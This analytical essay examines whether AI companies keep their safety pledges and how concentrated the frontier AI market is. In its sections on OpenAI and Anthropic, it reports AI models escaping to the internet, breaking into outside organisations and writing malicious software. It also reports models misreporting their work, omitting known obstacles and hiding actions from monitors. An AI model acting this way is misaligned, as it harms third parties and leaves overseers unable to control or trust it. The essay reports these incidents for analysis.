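The company says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the attack. OpenAI may be burning $45 billion a year, and at that rate $15 million lasts about three hours. The lost research time surely cost more, but outsiders can't estimate how much. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds a continuing cost of roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to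 run the models it watches. OpenAI once promised the same percentage to the Superalignment team, but the monitoring has a much more immediate commercial purpose because it helps to stop OpenAI's models from breaking into other companies.

OpenAI presents the August pause as proof that it keeps its promise to slow or stop work on "systems we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard". It did act on the promise, but only after an attack on another company, when any firm with good legal advice would probably have stopped to fix the problem.

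The next pause came within weeks, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their enclosures, and fixed the flaws they found. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had meanwhile found other weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when training resumed.

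In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Shelving a finished flagship while raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation looks like a real sacrifice, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do it, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product for the business customers it most wants.

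GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, less than two months later and just before Anthropic's stock-market debut. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was about level with the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and better at evading monitoring in some tests. It may still be an improvement on the version OpenAI shelved. But one stated reason for shelving that version was how it reported its work, and the replacement was worse in this respect than the model already on sale.

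OpenAI has also relaxed its view of what a Critical model requires. By late October it was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at the Critical level, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users at half the price of the previous Terra. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's own example of a use for Terra is reading invoices. OpenAI says Terra has the same protections as Astra, and its rules allow release on that basis, but it went from the first Critical model to a cheap one for office work in only eight weeks.

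### Anthropic's delays and its pledge to pause

The best evidence for Anthropic's restraint comes from before it had a product. In 2022 it kept the first Claude for safety research, though no public promise required it to. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by one widely reported estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Anthropic didn't open Claude to the public until March 2023. It can't have known how large the market would be, and it may have lacked the chips and staff to serve it, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. But Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first, which fits its stated reason of not wanting to set off a race. Its restraint delayed that race by a few months at most, because OpenAI went ahead.

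Anthropic faced a smaller test in February 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, required it to check each new model for dangerous abilities. TIME has reported that the company delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days because a trial suggested the model might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic's sales were running at about $1 billion a year, so the delay put at risk only a fraction of ten days' revenue, which was less than $30 million. A drug company would also delay a launch over a worrying late result. The case shows that the tests could delay a launch for days, but not that they could do so for a year.

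Anthropic had once promised to accept a much longer delay. *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024) quotes its March 2023 statement that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. In the first version of the policy, that September, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safety work fell behind. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

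A week before the change took effect, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted Amodei in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* as saying that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible". Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and he was trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year. He had also said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing as a company". Nobody has shown that investors asked for the new policy. But a promise to stop is hard to reconcile with that growth target, and the company removed the promise when keeping it was becoming expensive.

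Anthropic's defenders can point to Gan's finding that one laboratory's restraint achieves little while its rivals carry on. Publicly withdrawing a promise is also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it. Even so, the new condition comes close to making the counterfactual argument company policy. Anthropic will consider stopping when it is comfortably ahead, which is when it has the least to lose by stopping. Its six-week delay in November fits the new condition, since it had the top-ranked model at the time.

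In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes risk reports and lets outsiders criticise them. In the February report, it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim may still be correct. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the material, and few companies would invite such a verdict, but the new policy doesn't oblige it to do anything in response. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's AI safety law, which he takes as a sign that it will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

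### Mythos, the Pentagon and the breaches

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it temporarily gave up sales to everyone else. The danger was real. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies, reports that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful. A wave of break-ins traced to Claude would have been ruinous, and the restricted release made Mythos famous.

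The sacrifice was also short, since Anthropic released a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, in June. Anthropic had judged the release safe enough, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* dates the order to 12 June and its removal to 30 June, though it describes the order as a ban on giving Mythos to foreigners.

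Anthropic's dispute with the US military is its clearest recent case of accepting losses for a principle. It had ruled out the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, Anthropic refused and lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon then banned its technology. The contract was small, at most 1.4 per cent of a year's revenue at the February rate, but the ban could have done more damage, because companies that supply the military might have had to drop Claude too. Amodei could not have been sure how far the government would go. Refusing also had benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps within days, according to TechCrunch, and many of Anthropic's staff would have been angry if it had given in. Those benefits don't make the refusal insincere, but they make it unclear whether Anthropic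 lost overall, and it may even have gained.

The limits Anthropic defended were also narrow, and the firm could keep to them without knowing how its technology had been used. The military used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to media reports cited by NDTV. When Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

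Anthropic's claim to be more careful than OpenAI suffered most in July, when it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September. It says it halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

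The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That is more than Anthropic's total, but the two aren't comparable because they depend on how widely each firm searched and what it counted as an incident. Both firms connected dangerous models to the internet by mistake and neither noticed in time, which is what matters for premise 3. Anthropic's extra care evidently didn't fully extend to how it configured its test machines.

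### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

These three have made fewer promises that anyone can check. Google and other companies had promised to publish safety information about their major models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety summary about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental, but sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its promise. Publishing on time would have put almost no burden on Google, so the lapse suggests that Google gave the promise low priority, not that competition made it impossible to keep.

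Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that open-source AI was "the path forward", and he presented Meta's commitment to it as long-term. Meta then did not release the weights of its April 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, though it released a smaller open-weight model in August. Withholding the flagship's weights was a reversal, although those who think open weights are dangerous will see it as an improvement. It came when Meta had spent heavily to catch up and had more to protect.

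xAI promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the following February. It published a draft on time and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six. The content was weak as well. According to the Future of Life Institute, nothing in xAI's procedures connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release, and there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, so a leader's fear of the technology clearly doesn't guarantee a careful firm.

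| Case | Promise | What the firm did | Likely cost to the firm | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Superalignment, 2023–24 | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | Reportedly refused requests, then dissolved the team | None; it kept the chips | Chips were scarce |
| OpenAI: restructuring, 2025 | Non-profit control and capped returns | Kept formal control, removed the cap | None; it unlocked investment | It needed capital to survive |
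| OpenAI: August 2026 pause | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | Paused some training for two weeks | Research time, extra monitoring | Damage control after an attack |
| OpenAI: September 2026 pause | Slow or stop if unable to safeguard | Paused for at most eleven days | Research time | Same |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Same | Shelved it, released 6.2 within two months | A delayed flagship | Poor product |
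| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022 | None in public | Held it back until 2023 | Possibly very large | Few chips, uncertain demand |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test before release | Delayed it ten days | Under $30 million | Ordinary product testing |
| Anthropic: scaling policy, 2026 | Pause if safety falls behind | Dropped the pledge | None; it removed a constraint | Pausing alone achieves little |
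| Anthropic: Mythos, 2026 | Limit access to dangerous models | Restricted it for about two months | Some lost sales | Liability and publicity |
| Anthropic: Pentagon, 2026 | No mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Refused, lost the contract | Up to $200 million, plus a ban | Goodwill of customers and staff |
| Anthropic: breaches, 2026 | Contain dangerous models | Failed, disclosed, paused some work | Several weeks of some training | Disclosure was hard to avoid |
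| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Publish safety information | Published about three weeks late | None | The release was experimental |
| Meta: open weights, 2026 | Long-term openness | Closed its flagship | None; it protected an asset | Safety |
| xAI: framework, 2025 | Publish by February | Final version six months late | None | Small, hurried company |

The two decisions that are hardest to explain by commercial motive are both Anthropic's, one about the first Claude and the other about the Pentagon. They are some evidence that Anthropic is more willing than its rivals to accept a loss. But Anthropic also made the clearest retreat, on the kind of promise that would matter most in an emergency. OpenAI's record before 2026 is poor, but its 2026 pauses are at least as substantial as anything Anthropic did in the same months.

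### How independent reviewers rate the firms

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its latest ratings of nine AI companies in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas, on the American scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

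| Firm | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |

Anthropic ranked first, as it had in the previous edition. How much this supports premise 3 depends on which firm would take Anthropic's place. Anthropic scored 2 points higher than xAI, the difference between a C and an F, but only about 0.4 higher than OpenAI, which is roughly one step on the scale. In existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+. The ratings therefore support the claim that the world is better off with Anthropic at the front than with xAI, but give much less support for preferring Anthropic to OpenAI.

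The reviewers' evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's breaches or any of the pauses. The institute admits that it mostly can't verify what companies say and can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a firm that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well. The indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one, in which it fell from fourth to seventh.

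Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, the French company that came last, complained that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. These points give reason to doubt the exact scores, and perhaps the low marks for open developers. They give less reason to doubt how the closed American firms rank against each other, because a panel worried about extinction has no obvious reason to favour one over another.

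### What rivals copied, and how well

If Anthropic's race to the top works, other firms should adopt its practices soon after Anthropic does, in versions about as strong. The best example is the scaling policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind released their versions, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework, three and eight months later respectively. Meta and xAI released theirs in February 2025, about seventeen months after Anthropic.

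Amodei's account predicts that order, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. METR, which has no frontier model, helped develop the idea. The British government asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already preparing its framework by then. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta published its framework and xAI its draft that month. The deadline explains their timing much better than competition for recruits does. Anthropic probably made the idea easier to accept by showing that a company could adopt it and keep growing. But governments seem to have done more than Anthropic to spread it to the reluctant firms, which counts against a strict version of premise 4.

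The copies vary in strength. OpenAI's rule about halting at Critical was, on paper, as demanding as Anthropic's original pledge. Google's policy leaves unclear who could stop a release against executives' wishes, according to the Future of Life Institute, and xAI's thresholds are not binding. The institute also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its own pledge ten months later. Firms that watch one another can evidently weaken their commitments together as well as strengthen them, though this sequence doesn't establish that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

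Embedded evaluators spread much faster. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and later that month the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. Neither firm has given the evaluators access to everything employees can see, so OpenAI's version seems about as strong as Anthropic's, and both fall short of the promise. OpenAI could also build on the METR and Redwood pilot, which had already taken place. Recruits can hardly have had time to influence the decision. A better explanation is that both companies had just had embarrassing security failures and wanted to reassure governments.

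OpenAI also adopted a version of Anthropic's position on military use. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, it announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it had the same prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics replied that the agreement relied largely on existing law, which could change. If OpenAI's limits hold, Anthropic's refusal set a standard for the industry even though Anthropic lost the work. Otherwise, OpenAI gained business because a rival refused to drop its limits, and the next firm to face such a demand will have less reason to refuse.

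Other evidence from Anthropic is harder to interpret. Anthropic says in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it gave away costly data from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to encourage a race to the top, and that one dataset was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Some of the people who downloaded it probably used it to build safer models. But Anthropic did not need a leading model to publish the data, and a university could have published it too.

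## Market data on how concentrated frontier AI is

The number of firms that can build frontier AI partly determines how much one firm's caution matters. If there is room for only one or two, it matters which firms they are and what they do with their power. But a careful leader can't keep a dangerous capability to itself for long if rivals can catch up within months. Today's small group of leaders could be an economic necessity, temporary, or the result of choices that companies and governments could have made differently.

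### The case for natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of customers grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a competitive model costs $10 billion and answering all customers' questions costs another $5 billion. One firm can serve everyone for $15 billion, but two firms that each train a model spend $25 billion between them. If customers pay $20 billion in total, a single firm makes $5 billion, while two firms splitting the market equally lose $2.5 billion each, and one of them will probably give up. If the market grows to $60 billion and the cost of answering questions rises to $15 billion, one firm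 would still be cheaper than two, but each of the two would make $12.5 billion, so both could survive.

Firms that are already ahead have other advantages. Their users' questions and reactions give them more data to train on, which may improve the model and attract more users. The chips they need are scarce, and in February 2024 Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Good researchers like to work where they can use the most computing power. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also made deals with particular developers. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Google became Anthropic's preferred one, though Microsoft and Google also build competing models.

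When Korinek and Vipra first wrote about this market, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. Little more than a year later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024 and that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer, so nobody earns back the cost of training.

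The fierce competition could be temporary. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms also went through years of competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled each year, which reduces the number of firms a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and they cannot tell whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster. They also play down the advantage of having user data, because it is not the main source of improvement in these models.

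### Why followers may keep catching up

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue that the AI industry is neither a natural monopoly nor too concentrated today. They give three reasons: followers can catch up cheaply, user data no longer drives progress, and a little market power may encourage innovation.

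Catching up is cheap partly because better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of capability. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that this cost halves every eight months, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $12.5 million to match two years later. They compare this to a hypothetical nineteenth-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track fell that quickly. The first company to build a line would soon face a competitor that had paid much less for its own.

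Capability also rises slowly with computing power. Goldstein and Salib say it follows a power law, in which doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. If doubling performance took a thousand times as much computing, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would get 79 per cent of the leader's performance. Their main real example is DeepSeek's V3, which DeepSeek reported training for just over $5 million in late 2024. It far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's method.

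User data matters less because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. This requires good problems, such as mathematics with answers a computer can check, and realistic virtual environments. Developers' engineers can build both without many customers. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data might become important again if models have to learn practical jobs, such as an electrician's, by directing people over video.

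Goldstein and Salib's argument about innovation draws on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Firms innovate most when they face enough competition to need better products but can still profit from making them. A frontier AI firm might charge high prices for a few months, until followers offer something similar for much less, and then have to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib therefore suggest that governments do nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They particularly oppose regulating it like a public utility, because officials would have to decide which improvements to back when even leading experts disagree about what will work.

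Those who argue that the industry is open to new competitors have some further evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and computing power. Customers also like different things about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so one model may never suit everybody.

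These arguments make a strong case against a lasting monopoly on any particular level of capability. They are weaker against a small group of firms staying at the frontier, because someone has to pay to develop the next model before others can copy it. The essay also leaves out chips and cloud services, which Goldstein and Salib agree are more concentrated than AI models. And it treats faster innovation as a benefit, whereas premise 5 of the leadership claim treats acceleration as a drawback. Vipra and Korinek's earlier paper is more useful on that point. It notes that a concentrated industry might take more care over safety, because its firms would feel less pressure to release products quickly.

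AI companies could be very powerful even in a competitive market. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and together account for about 6 per cent of the world economy. Competition keeps their profit margins near 1 per cent, so they have no monopoly power in the economist's sense, but Goldstein and Salib accept that they would be immensely powerful. A competition authority might not object to such a market.

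### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. It runs from almost 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so a merger of the two largest firms in this example would raise the index to 5,400, compared with 3,400 for a merger of the two smallest.

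The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, depends heavily on which companies are counted as a single firm. At the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google DeepMind 7 per cent. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,470. But Microsoft was selling products that ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one supplier raises the index to 4,810.

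Even a market with an index of 3,000 may be contestable. The index measures shares at one moment, so it would be the same whether the four firms had held their positions for twenty years or swapped them every few months. If customers can switch easily and newcomers can raise the money to enter, a firm with 40 per cent of the market can't raise its prices much or let its product get worse. Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in third place within 17 months on a public leaderboard where users vote on answers. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. Few people can spend that much, though, and by October 2026 xAI was no longer in the top six on the Artificial Analysis index.

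Customers switch less freely in practice than in theory. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that a growing share of firms used more than one model, but most still concentrated their use on one. They think firms try several models mainly as an experiment before settling on one.

### How long leaders last and how far behind the others are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. From early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, to July 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest in that period, for just over three months.

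This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly on the best model, but it somewhat exaggerates how open the top position is. The durations measure how long each model led, and a company's new model can replace its own older one. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5, which took first place after its release in June 2026, was the first Anthropic model to lead the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. So one of the strongest firms went about two years without leading, while the top position changed every few weeks. Fable 5 scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160. Epoch's scores have a margin of error, so some changes of leader may not mean much.

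The leading firms are closer to each other than to the firms behind them. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, this lag is also a rough estimate of how far open models trail. The average is consistent with Goldstein and Salib's claim that followers are about six months behind. The 26-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index in October suggests that followers are further behind, unless the change of tests explains most of it.

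A follower can charge much less and still win few customers. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet open models provided less than 30 per cent of the text that customers bought. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi takes this as a sign that buyers care about far more than intelligence. They may be paying for reliability, support or a name they trust. Part of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, which sells access to many competing models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that OpenRouter's data cover just under 1 per cent of the market. Its customers are also probably more willing to switch models than most.

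The market looks more crowded when price is considered. The OECD's June 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. The number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years. But a developer can join this group by selling a modest model very cheaply, so the figure doesn't mean that eight companies can build frontier AI. Lower prices don't always mean lower bills, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

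### Revenue, investment and computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to have similar revenue. The best recent figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters and Axios. These figures are annualised, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. For the cloud companies, the table shows total planned capital spending, including spending outside AI, as reported by Fortune and SiliconANGLE.

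| Company | Measure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unaudited, unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Annualised revenue, July 2026 | More than $65 billion | Unaudited, one unnamed source |
| Anthropic | Computing costs, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Press report |
| Amazon | Capital spending, 2026 | About $220 billion | Company plan |
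| Alphabet (Google) | Capital spending, 2026 | $195–205 billion | Company plan |

Google and Meta sell AI mostly as part of larger businesses, so it is hard to separate the revenue from their models and calculate an exact concentration index. If the revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are right, all the other developers would need about $90 billion in revenue between them, divided among many small firms, to bring the index down to 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. That seems unlikely with Google in the market, so frontier AI is probably highly concentrated by that standard.

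The same figures suggest that the market currently has room for more than one firm. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than quadrupled in under six months, from about $14 billion in February, while frontier training costs were estimated to triple each year over the long run. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $13 billion a year on computing other than serving paying customers, a fifth of its annualised revenue in July. Goldstein and Salib underestimated how large these costs would become relative to the cost of serving customers, but they were right that revenue could grow fast enough to cover them. If revenue stopped growing while training costs kept rising, the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra describe would become much more likely.

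Newcomers have the least chance in chips and cloud services. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics chips in 2023, according to the OECD, and that share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 8,100. The three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of their market, and even an equal split among them would give an index just above 1,800. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. The OECD brief gives a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, but after first-quarter results the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned spending by just four of them. Even Anthropic's record share sale in November raised less than half of what Amazon plans to spend this year. An AI developer with the best model can therefore still depend on a competitor for the machines that run it.

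### Whether coding agents and cyber defence entrench two firms

In December 2025 the economics writer Noah Smith wondered whether AI would become a vital business with low profits, like airlines or solar power. The economist Jason Furman similarly wrote that "the leading edge of A.I. has become fiercely competitive". By spring 2026 Smith was much less sure that profits would be low. He argued in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that coding agents, which can build an application or analyse data on their own, had given businesses a reason to pay a lot for AI. He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated this market, and that Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up.

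Smith expects cyber defence to strengthen the two leaders further. A bank defending itself against a hacker probably needs a model at least as good as the hacker's, whereas with most products a cheaper version eventually becomes good enough. If both sides keep buying the latest model, its maker can charge a great deal. Smith sees the same pattern in other contests, such as financial trading and lawsuits. This is a serious challenge to Goldstein and Salib, because a model with 79 per cent of the leading model's performance may be adequate for summarising a document but lose almost every contest against it.

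There is some evidence that strong models have changed cyber security. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. This fits Smith's view that defenders need the best models, though the need could fall once they have fixed the flaws those models can find. He thinks defenders will have to pay even if attackers give up, because someone still has to search for the flaws.

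Events since then have not clearly favoured two firms. Google's best model was close behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic in November, and OpenAI was selling Terra, one of its Critical-level models, at half the previous price. Smith acknowledged that Google and the Chinese firms might catch up if progress slowed. He and Furman could both be right if the leaders compete fiercely with each other while pulling further ahead of everyone else. It would help to know whether businesses keep paying a large premium for the newest model when a cheaper one is nearly as good.

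Restricting a dangerous model can also give leading firms' partners an advantage. When Anthropic offered Mythos to selected organisations first, it gave defenders time to fix their software, but also gave those organisations a tool their competitors couldn't buy. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large companies in cloud services, cyber security and finance. A firm can have a good safety reason for restricting a model and still gain commercially from deciding who gets access.

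### What competition authorities have found

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies were also developing their own AI. The staff thought the partnerships might affect access to computing power and engineers (MLex, *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study*, 2025). They also found that a cloud company could learn sensitive technical and business information about its partner that others might not have.

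Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said that such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. But the study did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with only part of the study and stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement.

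Britain's Competition and Markets Authority raised similar concerns in 2024, warning that companies controlling chips or data might restrict access to them, that established firms might use their power in other markets to distort competition in AI, and that partnerships might extend that power. But it didn't block the deals it examined. It decided that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under merger law, and in March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft had also hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. The authority treated that arrangement as a merger but cleared it.

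The European Commission also examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) argue that many of the concerns about competition they raised in 2024 have proved justified, and that computing power is still the most important bottleneck despite the spread of efficient open models.

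Merger law mostly concerns who controls a company, but a supplier can have a lot of influence without control. In October 2024 OpenAI asked its new investors not to back its rivals, according to Korinek and Vipra. By February 2026 Amazon, already a major investor in Anthropic, had joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, as had Nvidia, whose chips both developers have used. In the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, OpenAI and Anthropic count as entirely separate competitors, although Amazon now has a stake in both, sells computing power and builds its own models.

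High training costs help explain why AI developers wanted rich partners, but they don't explain exclusive contracts or early access for favoured customers. Companies chose those terms, and governments could limit them without making it harder to train a model. Korinek and Vipra suggest closer review of partnerships and, as models become more like a public utility, rules against discriminating between customers. The OECD warns that intervening early may hamper innovation, while intervening late may leave the leading firms too entrenched to challenge.

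## Whether the rules leading firms ask for would protect them from rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask governments for binding safety rules, and present this as part of responsible leadership. If those rules would also keep challengers out, the firms' influence over policy counts against premise 6, that their power will stay accountable. President Trump dismissed the requests in September by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But industry leaders have often asked for regulation that they expected to hurt their rivals more than themselves.

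### Why a firm might want regulation

The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. When Congress passed a stronger law in 1906, they argued mainly about who would pay for the inspectors, and got the Treasury to pay. Their smaller competitors then had to meet the same requirements with less money. The commentator Malone says in a newsletter, *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, that something very similar is happening in AI.

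The economist George Stigler set out the general theory of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit because a few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. He expected industries to seek subsidies, control over who can enter the market, curbs on substitute products, and help with fixing prices. If the theory applies to AI, leading firms will lobby for licences that newcomers struggle to get, limits on open-weight models, and permission to coordinate with one another.

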